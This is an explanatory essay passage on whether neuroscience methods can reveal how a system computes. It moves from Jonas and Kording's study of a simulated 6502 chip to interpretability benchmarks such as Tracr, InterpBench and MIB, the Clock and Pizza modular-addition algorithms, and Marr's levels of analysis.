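They could say what a satisfying answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next one. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The part that does this contains a one-byte adder, which consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from the previous column, and computes

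sum = 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, otherwise 0
carry = 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1, otherwise 0

A good explanation of the chip describes each level in terms of the one below. Jonas and Kording also cite the levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed, which the section on understanding a network explains. Another standard they mention is describing a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it.

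### Wiring and lesions

The chip's wiring diagram was complete, unlike the worm's. Jonas and Kording had previously written an algorithm that groups cells by their connections and the distances between them, and they used it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. One group of transistors held values from one clock tick to the next, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

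These groups correspond to real functions, but the algorithm only sorts transistors. Jonas and Kording could label the groups by function because they knew the chip. A neuroscientist would probably call the groups cell types, although the chip has only one type of transistor. The diagram had been essential for building the simulation, but no algorithm could derive the registers and adders from it.

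In their lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Result of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) A transistor that is stuck on can send a signal it shouldn't, so holding each one off might have given different numbers.

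A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, which any program can use. Suppose a lesion makes a one-bit adder give the wrong answer only when all three inputs are 1. A game that never gives the adder those inputs while starting up will run, but one that does may crash. The adder does the same job in both games, and the outcomes differ because of the games' code, which is stored in memory outside the chip.

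### Tuning curves and spike words

Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as something like a spike. They then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the system had just displayed in *Space Invaders*. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some of the tuning curves had a single peak, like those of orientation-selective cells in a cat, and others were more complicated.

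None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They think the transistors' tuning to brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game. If the chip is doing different work when bright pixels appear, any transistor involved in that work will seem to respond to brightness. Researchers who can choose the pixels independently of everything else can rule this out, but Jonas and Kording were observing the chip as it ran a game.

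They next looked at "spike words", the patterns of on and off across 64 transistors at one moment. Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors act more or less independently. But shuffling the data to remove any coordination greatly changed the distribution of how many transistors fired together.

Weak correlations can add up in this way in any large group. If N units each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

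N × v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 64 units and a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the units' summed activity is about four times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists had found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination in living tissue, and often assume that it reveals something about how neurons interact. The chip's very simple interactions produce closely similar statistics, so these statistics are weak evidence of what kind of system produced them.

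### Rhythms and causes

Electrodes also pick up slow voltage changes from many cells at once, called local field potentials. To imitate these, Jonas and Kording added up the switching in each of several regions of the chip and smoothed the result. The signal's power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which neuroscientists often take as a sign that a brain keeps itself near a critical point between order and disorder. Different regions also had their own rhythms, and some researchers think such rhythms help brain areas communicate.

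The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computations and carry no messages. A processor designed by a small team is also unlikely to have organised itself towards a critical point. A brain could still use its rhythms, but observing them isn't evidence that it does.

Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality to look for influences between five regions. This method tests whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another signal, Y, better than Y's own past does:

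G = ln(prediction error from Y's past / prediction error from the pasts of both Y and X)

The errors here are measured as variances. If adding X halves the error, G is ln 2, or about 0.69. If adding X doesn't reduce the error, G is 0.

| Finding | Known design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic | Correct |
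| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (*Donkey Kong*) | Wrong, since they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers (*Pitfall*) | Wrong |

Granger causality measures prediction, and one signal, X, can predict another, Y, without affecting it. If a third signal reaches X after one step and Y after two, X will predict Y. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions, but it can't correct for an unrecorded cause.

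In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) later measured how much this method misses. They changed the state of individual transistors and checked which others behaved differently during the next half-tick of the clock. In one stretch of the simulation, one transistor affected the other in only about 300 of 36,000 pairs. They then scored how well several methods identified the causal pairs from recordings alone. A perfect score was 1, and random guessing on that stretch would score about 0.01. On *Donkey Kong*, Granger causality scored 0.13 on average. A transformer they had trained on examples with known causes scored 0.48, and did about as well on the two games it had never seen.

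The recordings therefore contained much more causal information than a standard method extracted. But the transformer learned to extract it by training on thousands of interventions with known results, and neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain.

The same experiments show why a wiring diagram isn't enough. Changing transistor 134 at one moment affected no other transistor, despite its connections. Changing transistor 452 affected many others at one moment, but few or almost none at two earlier moments.

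### Six components

Finally, Jonas and Kording applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method approximates the activity of each transistor as a weighted sum of a few shared signals, none of which can go below zero. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals they knew to be important in the chip. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

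These findings are correct, and a neuroscientist who found such components might say that the population "encodes" reading and writing. But they explain very little about how the chip computes, since the clock ticks the same way whatever program is running. Methods like this look for components that account for as much of the activity as possible, which favours signals that reach many transistors over those that involve only a few, such as the two numbers the chip is adding.

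PCA, which neuroscientists often use to look for neural manifolds, has the same bias. A clear, low-dimensional pattern in a brain recording may reflect a signal shared by many cells, while the computation may lie in small variations that PCA leaves out.

Jonas and Kording list some weaknesses in their analysis. They studied the chip as it started up three games, which involves few of its possible states. Their method could find only linear relationships, and it didn't look for a hierarchy.

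### What they recommend

Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure, but not how the processor handles information, and that collecting more data would not have helped. They say neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. They suggest three improvements:

- Experiments should isolate one computation. If the chip had repeated the same arithmetic operation over and over, a lesion that disrupted it would have meant much more.
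- Researchers need better theories. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.
- Methods of analysis should look for hierarchical structure, or combine recordings from several processors.

They also recommend testing methods on systems with a known design before using them on brains. Lindsay (2022) took up this idea in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, using trained networks instead of the chip.

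### Whether a chip is a fair test

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some audience members loved it and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Anthony Zador agreed that current methods may never reveal how the brain computes. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science welcomed the paper's "message of humility".

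Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas brains evolved, have many backup circuits, and change their connections whenever they learn. He also pointed out that a processor can run any program, while in a brain "the software is the hardware".

Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from chips to brains requires care, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small and deterministic, and it has one kind of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. Their results don't prove that the methods fail on brains, but anyone who relies on one of these methods now has to explain why it should work there when it failed on something simpler.

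Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. The games' code is stored in memory, so the lesion study couldn't have found *Donkey Kong* in the microprocessor. In a brain, however, the difference between two skills is at least partly in the connections.

Language models fall somewhere in between. Their weights stay fixed while the prompt determines the task, much as a chip can run different programs without changing. But the weights also store facts, such as which state Dallas is in. The neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add months also do ordinary addition. A researcher who tested only months could easily have called them "month neurons", which would be the same mistake as concluding that a chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

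*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, explains why the methods might work better on brains and trained networks than on chips. Engineers design each level of a computer to be independent of the others, so that the same program can run on different hardware. As a result, transistors have little to do with anything on the screen. Evolution and learning can't redesign one level separately, so they adjust many small parts at once according to how well the whole system does. This may tie the parts more closely to things in the outside world, which would explain why researchers found a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston but no transistor that corresponds to Donkey Kong.

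The essay presents this as a guess, though it fits much of what researchers have found in networks. But the two cases aren't directly comparable, because the evidence for interpretable parts in networks often includes steering or patching, and Jonas and Kording tried neither on the chip. Their purely observational methods found transistors with good tuning curves, just as annotators found meaning in random directions in BERT. The essay concludes that neuroscientists can find and sometimes control meaningful variables in both brains and language models, but can't yet explain either as thoroughly as engineers can explain a machine.

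### Whether better experiments would have worked

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, written for Stanford's neuroscience institute, Tyler Benster argues that Jonas and Kording left out the most useful experiment, stimulating small groups of transistors and observing the result. A researcher who applied every combination of two inputs to a small circuit and got 0 only when both inputs were 1 would know that it was a NAND gate. The same approach could then identify adders and finally, with the wiring diagram, the whole hierarchy.

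This would probably work on a chip, but the researcher has to know which transistors belong together and which wires are the inputs. Jonas and Kording said this kind of theory was missing. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize the practice of making one lesion at a time. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays *Space Invaders* poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Removing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, so a malfunctioning part can evidently do more harm than a missing one.

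They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. A unit's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when it joins the network, taken over every order in which the units could be added one by one. Suppose either of two units can score 100 points alone, and both together also score 100. Removing either one doesn't lower the score, so neither seems to matter when units are lesioned one at a time. In the Shapley calculation, each unit adds 100 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so each gets 50.

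Neuron 0 was the most important unit when its effect was averaged over 1,000 random lesion orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found pairs of units in which lesioning the second restored performance that lesioning the first had disrupted. Neurologists had already seen this in brains and call it the Sprague effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's method ranks parts more reliably, but Jonas and Kording wanted to know what the parts do. Even a perfect Shapley value for a transistor would show only how much *Donkey Kong* depends on it, not that it is part of an adder. To find out what neuron 0 did, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's mechanism separately.

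Several of the chip results were right, such as the clock, the read-write signal and half of the Granger findings in the table, and that is some progress for a system this complicated. But a researcher who didn't already know the design could not have distinguished those findings from the two wrong ones, or learned that the tuning curves were irrelevant.

### What access does and doesn't give

Chris Olah's blog post *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) responds optimistically to these worries, at least for artificial networks. It lists six advantages that make these networks easier to study than brains, and argues that interpretability researchers should exploit them ruthlessly. The simulated chip also had most of these advantages over brains.

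| Advantage of an artificial network | Did the simulated chip have it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record every neuron, without noise, on any number of inputs | Yes, though Jonas and Kording used only three games |
| They know every connection and its strength | Yes, including how each transistor responds to its inputs |
| Networks reuse weights, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study | Partly, since there is one type of transistor but 3,510 sets of connections |
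| They can construct an input from scratch to activate a given neuron | Not tried |
| They can remove, activate or edit any part | Yes, though Jonas and Kording only made single lesions |
| Different teams can study exactly the same network | Yes |

The third advantage depends on the network. Olah estimates that early vision in InceptionV1 involves about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a team to study each one, compared with about 150 million cells in the first visual area of the human cortex. Language models also reuse their weights, applying the same ones at each position in the text, but Llama 3.1 8B still has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

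The fourth advantage, which makes feature visualisation possible, is the most important difference from the chip study. Everything in an optimised image is there because it activated the neuron, apart from the effects of the constraints. This would have helped Jonas and Kording with the brightness curves, where they could only see which events happened together. Neuroscientists have tried the same method using an artificial network as a model of a real cell, but Olah doubts that everything in the resulting image would affect the real cell.

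Olah also mentions that researchers studying artificial networks don't have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment, but adds that people should consider whether these networks might eventually deserve moral concern.

Five years later, in the talk to computational neuroscientists in Lisbon, Olah argued that if researchers can't understand language models, which are easier to study, they probably can't understand brains either. The blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* agreed, noting that biologists couldn't understand a radio in 2002 and neuroscientists couldn't understand a microprocessor in 2017. Its answer for chatbots was "Maybe?" The talk went over badly, and the blogger thought this was partly because many in the audience wanted to understand brains in particular, not intelligent systems in general.

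Access makes experiments easier, but Jonas and Kording had nearly complete access and it wasn't enough for them to understand the chip. Their simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, with no noise and no missing transistors. The neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli made a similar point about artificial networks, which *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) repeats: people can simulate these networks completely, yet most machine-learning researchers would admit they don't understand them.

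Jonas and Kording could at least tell that their methods had failed, because they knew the chip's design. Nobody has a comparable description of a large language model, so the same methods could fail there without anyone noticing.

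## Testing interpretability methods on networks whose mechanism is known

Jonas and Kording recommended trying methods on a system people already understand before using them on brains. They used a chip, but a trained network is closer to a brain, and most neuroscience methods can be applied to one unchanged. Lindsay noted in 2022 that a few don't transfer. Methods for studying brain rhythms, or noise shared between cells, are of little use on trained networks, which normally have neither.

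Lindsay also saw an advantage in not knowing how the test network works, because a researcher who knows the answer may be guided by it and give the method the credit. The chip study illustrates the risk, since Jonas and Kording could match groups of transistors to functions only because they knew the design. Lindsay would instead judge a method by the experiments it leads to, on four levels:

1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
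2. They give some intuition, but not enough to act on.
3. They suggest a specific new experiment.
4. That experiment confirms them.

Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. A method related to PCA might split a layer's activity into components that vary with the digit and components that vary with the noise. If the split is right, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate.

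Lindsay and David Bau argued for such testing in 2023. They expected the tests to reveal something about networks and brains, but most of all about the tools, according to Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, which excerpts their paper. The Transmitter reports that "neural systems understanding" is Lindsay's name for a single science that would merge the fields that study brains and AI.

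A wrong explanation can still lead to a correct prediction. For example, removing the noise components might help the digit network even if it normally handles noise another way. To check the explanation itself, a researcher needs a network whose mechanism is known, and the surest way to get one is to build it.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, while others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

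One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It needs one operation of each kind:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? (MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far (attention head) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr lists the program's operations and their dependencies, works out every value each operation could produce, and converts each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block. It then arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights. The compiled model for this program has a residual stream with 14 entries, of which twelve hold the input, one holds whether the token is an x, and one holds the fraction. The first attention step and the last MLP step do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate, so an interpretability method that found a role for either would be wrong.

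Tracr models are unrealistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of the models' weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues also left out the rescaling of the residual stream, which in ordinary language models masks part of the effect of removing an attention head. A method could therefore succeed on a Tracr model without being tested against that problem.

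Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped features the program did not need and stored less important ones in superposition, much as the toy models of superposition had. But the projection does not change the rest of the model, so parts that contained only zeros still do.

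### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained a new, more ordinary transformer to use the intended circuit from a compiled model. They assigned each step of the circuit to a part of the transformer, such as one attention head, and used activation patching as a training signal.

Suppose the circuit adds two numbers and multiplies the sum by a third number. For the input 1, 2, 3, the sum is 3 and the answer is 9. For the input 4, 1, 2, the sum is 5. Putting that 5 into the first calculation would give 5 × 3 = 15. During training, the program takes the head assigned to the sum, copies its activation from the second run into the first, and penalises the network unless it outputs 15. After enough of these swaps, the head has to carry the sum.

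This method, interchange intervention training, already existed, but it does not constrain the parts outside the circuit, so they can affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty that applies when swapping the activation of one of these parts changes the answer. Without this penalty, the parts often affected the output. With it, patching them or setting them to their averages had little effect, but setting them to zero changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, although many researchers distrust zero ablation.

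InterpBench contains 86 models with known circuits. The circuits in 85 of them come from compiled programs, and the last model contains a simplified version of a circuit from GPT-2 small.

### From a planted circuit to a score

The GPT-2 circuit supplies the name "Mary" in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. In the planted version, one head finds the name that occurs twice, another passes that information on, and a third raises the score of every name except the repeated one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind for *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and tested which methods could find its connections.

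One candidate, attribution patching, avoids patching each connection by using the kind of estimate that Arora and colleagues made for neurons:

estimated effect = (a − a′) × slope

Here a is the activity one part sends on the original sentence, and a′ is its activity on a sentence with a different answer. The slope is how fast the model's preference for the right name changes with that activity. If a is 3, a′ is 1 and the slope is 0.5, the estimate is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the two sentences. For example, a ReLU neuron that is off on the original sentence has a slope of zero, even if the other sentence would switch it on. A refined version averages the slope over several points between the two sentences.

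Each method ranks the connections. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should average 0.5. For example, if a method gives the two planted connections estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 and the other three 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the planted connection ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the method scores 0.83.

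Nobody knows which connections in an ordinary language model truly belong to the circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference that survives when only the circuit works normally. They tested circuits that kept from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and averaged the distance between faithfulness and 1 across those sizes. The best score is 0, and a method whose circuits recovered 90% of the preference at every size would score 0.1.

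| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, averaged slopes | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

All three columns are for the names task. Attribution patching with averaged slopes did well throughout, which is the best evidence here that a method works. The other rows are harder to interpret. Patching every connection directly measures the effects that attribution patching estimates. It gave the best result on GPT-2 small but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effect of removing connections one at a time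 may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, a method that compares what one part writes with what the next part reads without intervening, did almost as well as attribution patching on the planted circuit but barely beat guessing on Qwen.

A high faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee that a method has found the true connections. One planted model is too few to tell how often the two measures conflict, and its scores are noisy, since three random rankings averaged 0.44 when they should have been close to 0.5. Sharkey and colleagues cite another problem with faithfulness. A circuit can match a model on average but describe it badly on individual sentences. For example, a circuit that produces half the model's preference on one sentence and 1.5 times that preference on another looks perfect on average.

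### Sparse autoencoders against plain activations

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues first write down the algorithm the model might be using. For addition, this could be the schoolbook method, which carries a 1 for 17 + 25 and nothing for 30 + 47. If the first sum used the carry from the second, the answer would be 32 instead of 42. They then take the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry for 30 + 47, copy it into the model's run on 17 + 25, and check whether the model answers 32.

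Most of the methods differ in how they divide the residual stream before choosing what to copy. Some use its individual entries, some its principal components, and some the features of a publicly available SAE. Distributed alignment search learns new directions, using the proposed algorithm as a guide. The simplest method copies the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

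| Variable | Learned directions | Plain entries | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a science quiz | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent a city is in | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Country a city is in | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |

Learned directions did best, as expected, since only that method uses the proposed algorithm to construct its features. SAE features did worse in every row than single entries of the residual stream, which Mueller and colleagues call "neurons". These entries are less likely to be meaningful than true neurons, which makes the result worse for SAEs. However, the researchers named every variable in advance, so the comparison did not test whether SAEs can discover unknown concepts.

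When nobody knows the true mechanism, weak results are hard to interpret, as with the carry in addition. The results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of a carry in Llama. Either the methods failed to find the variable or these models don't add by carrying. Researchers later found cycles in Llama's addition, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

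Other teams have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked especially well for finding circuits: combining several methods, and discarding components whose contribution to the behaviour is unstable. Nonlinear methods brought substantial gains in finding variables. These gains need more caution than the circuit results because a flexible enough method can construct a variable that the model never computes, which is also the usual worry about powerful probes. Researchers still disagree about which baselines and statistical standards such comparisons need.

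### How far the results carry over

Gupta and colleagues see their benchmark as a worst-case test because they expect a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny model to fail on a large one too. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. They ran five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was among the best and clearly beat subnetwork probing, although earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand couldn't separate the two. Plain attribution patching did badly. The team found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right answer. If so, attribution patching failed partly because of how they built the test.

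Passing such a test is also limited evidence that a method will work on a language model. Each InterpBench model runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because the InterpBench models have too few features for the results to mean much. Researchers have instead tested SAEs on artificial data, with mixed results.

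Neuroscientists' methods have also been tested on networks whose designs are known. *System identification of neural systems* used activations from such networks in place of brain recordings and checked whether scores such as CKA could identify the right design. The scores' success varied considerably and depended partly on factors unrelated to the design.

Sharkey and colleagues compare choosing test networks to biologists' choice of model organisms, such as fruit flies and mice. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on an equivalent. An ideal one would be open, require little compute to run, be typical of other networks, and be available in several copies trained from different random starting weights. Sharkey and colleagues warn that concentrating on small models could encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

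No published study seems to have applied SAEs or automated circuit discovery to a processor. The closest work is probably the one that trained a transformer to identify causal relationships among the 6502's transistors. A chip would be an unusually demanding test because engineers can describe it correctly at every level from the transistor to the instruction, whereas compiled transformers run simple programs, such as sorting a list or checking brackets. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because SAEs assume sparse features in superposition, and engineers did not design the chip that way.

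### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have also tested interpretability methods on networks trained on toy tasks, after working out by hand how the networks solve them. The standard example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic. A team led by Neel Nanda reverse-engineered it, and others later named the network's method the Clock algorithm.

The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network has only the coordinates of each point, so it adds the angles α and β by multiplying:

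cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks often use a different method, which it calls the Pizza algorithm. Such a network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 8 + 6, which makes 2 on a clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 falls on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

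The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 12 and 10. With a prime number in place of 12, no pair's midpoint is exactly at the centre, but some are close. A second copy of the algorithm that arranges the numbers in a different order can handle those pairs. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run several imperfect copies in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other.

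Both algorithms can give the right answers, so a researcher can't tell from a network's accuracy which one it uses. So training a network on modular addition doesn't provide a known mechanism the way compiling a program does. Someone has to analyse each trained network first, possibly with the same methods the test is meant to evaluate.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of a more abstract one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem gives conditions under which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about 3.93 apart, which narrows 59 possible answers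 to about 15. Other groups use other spacings, and the right answer is the one they all favour. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

Whether the two networks use the same algorithm thus depends on how abstractly a researcher describes them. A method that reported "approximate remainders" for both would be correct but would miss that one network multiplies where the other averages. Anyone who uses modular addition to score a method has to decide beforehand which description counts as the answer.

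## What would count as understanding a network

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of the three levels at which researchers can describe a system. He thought that understanding an information-processing system means knowing what problem it solves and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm.

### An adder at three levels

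Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, and Marr thought a full account should also explain why a shop needs addition. Addition fits the rules a shop's bills should follow. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each. Buying something and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall.

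The algorithm consists of a way of writing numbers and a series of steps. Suppose the register stores numbers in binary, so that 3 is 0011 and 6 is 0110. It can add them one column at a time, starting from the right:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

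The result is 1001, which is 9 in binary. The implementation is whatever carries out these steps, such as the transistors in a chip, the gears of a mechanical register, or a person with a pencil.

Knowing one level isn't enough to work out the others. A register could look up every sum in a table instead of adding column by column. Its answers would be the same, but the time it took might reveal the difference. With the column method, 0111 + 0001 takes longer than 0100 + 0001 because a carry has to pass through three columns, whereas a table lookup takes equally long for both.

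According to Lindsay, neuroscientists rarely state what kind of understanding they want, but it is usually close to Marr's algorithm level. They look for a simplified series of steps that leaves out most details of the activity. One example is the idea that the visual system "untangles" its representations so that later areas can recognise an object however it is placed or lit. This describes what the system achieves from stage to stage without specifying what individual cells do.

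Interpretability researchers often hope for something more exact. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares reverse engineering a network to recovering a computer program from its compiled form, with the network's parameters as the compiled program and its architecture as the machine that runs it. A compiled program once had readable source code, but sceptics doubt that a trained network has any equivalent, or that people could find it.

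### Behaviour before parts

Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. In 2017 John Krakauer and four co-workers applied this criticism to neuroscience as a whole. New tools let researchers record and control cells precisely, and many had started to treat a successful intervention as an explanation. But an intervention shows only that some cells matter for a behaviour. If researchers have described the behaviour wrongly, they will draw the wrong conclusion even from flawless data about the cells.

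Krakauer and colleagues discussed mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Many scientists concluded that these cells let the monkey understand other people's actions, but they needed behavioural evidence of what the monkeys understood, which the recordings couldn't provide. Labelling some transistors in the chip experiment "Donkey Kong transistors" is a similar mistake, because it treats a whole game as a single behaviour.

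Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers neglect this kind of evidence. Researchers already measure behaviour after they remove or patch a part, but they could also study unusual cases and patterns of error before looking inside. Errors in language models' addition show what researchers might learn. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, Llama sometimes gave the right answer plus 100. That error is easier to explain if the model tracks remainders than if it carries digits, because adding 100 doesn't change the remainders after dividing by 2, 5 or 10.

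Errors don't always identify the algorithm, though. Pizza networks often run several copies of their algorithm, and the other copies can compensate where one fails. Krakauer's argument is therefore a good reason to study behaviour first, but a weaker reason to expect behaviour to identify the algorithm.

### Networks without a short description

Kording, who co-wrote the chip study, later raised a deeper doubt with Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one, yet they can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by listing its calculations.

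Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short description of such a network exists. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, and people have written instruction books for it without finding a short set of rules for playing well. Even if each fact learned ruled out half the remaining games, it would take about 5,300 facts to single out one.

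A game that can be played out in a huge number of ways may still have a short rule for winning. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from heaps, a player can win from any winnable position by following one short rule, however large the heaps are. Lillicrap and Kording's better argument is that the world is full of detail. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates these facts, so any system that knows them has to store them. Other researchers had found it hard to compress networks trained on the ImageNet photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions weren't readable.

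Some neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description, like temperature and pressure in physics, which summarise a gas without describing each atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas atoms are interchangeable and retain the effects of past events only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of an animal's whole life.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for understanding in a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, which people can write down and reuse. For brains, that means studying anatomy and the rules by which connections change. The human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, so the part of the brain's design that evolution specifies may be small enough to understand. They recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns before trying to explain how it works.

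The recipe explains what networks have in common better than it explains how they differ. The image classifiers that identified fish by anglers' fingers had ordinary architectures, objectives and learning rules. The fault came from the training photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording say the training data is the part of the recipe nobody can summarise. Shorter descriptions of the trained network may also exist. The 2020 review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* makes this point, noting that only certain sets of weights do well on real images, so researchers can ask what those sets share.

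The argument also mainly concerns complete descriptions of what a network does. A partial description can be right about how a network handles months without covering how it handles balloons. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't have written out all the geographic knowledge in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but after studying one prompt they could change which capital the model named.

### The cost of finding a circuit

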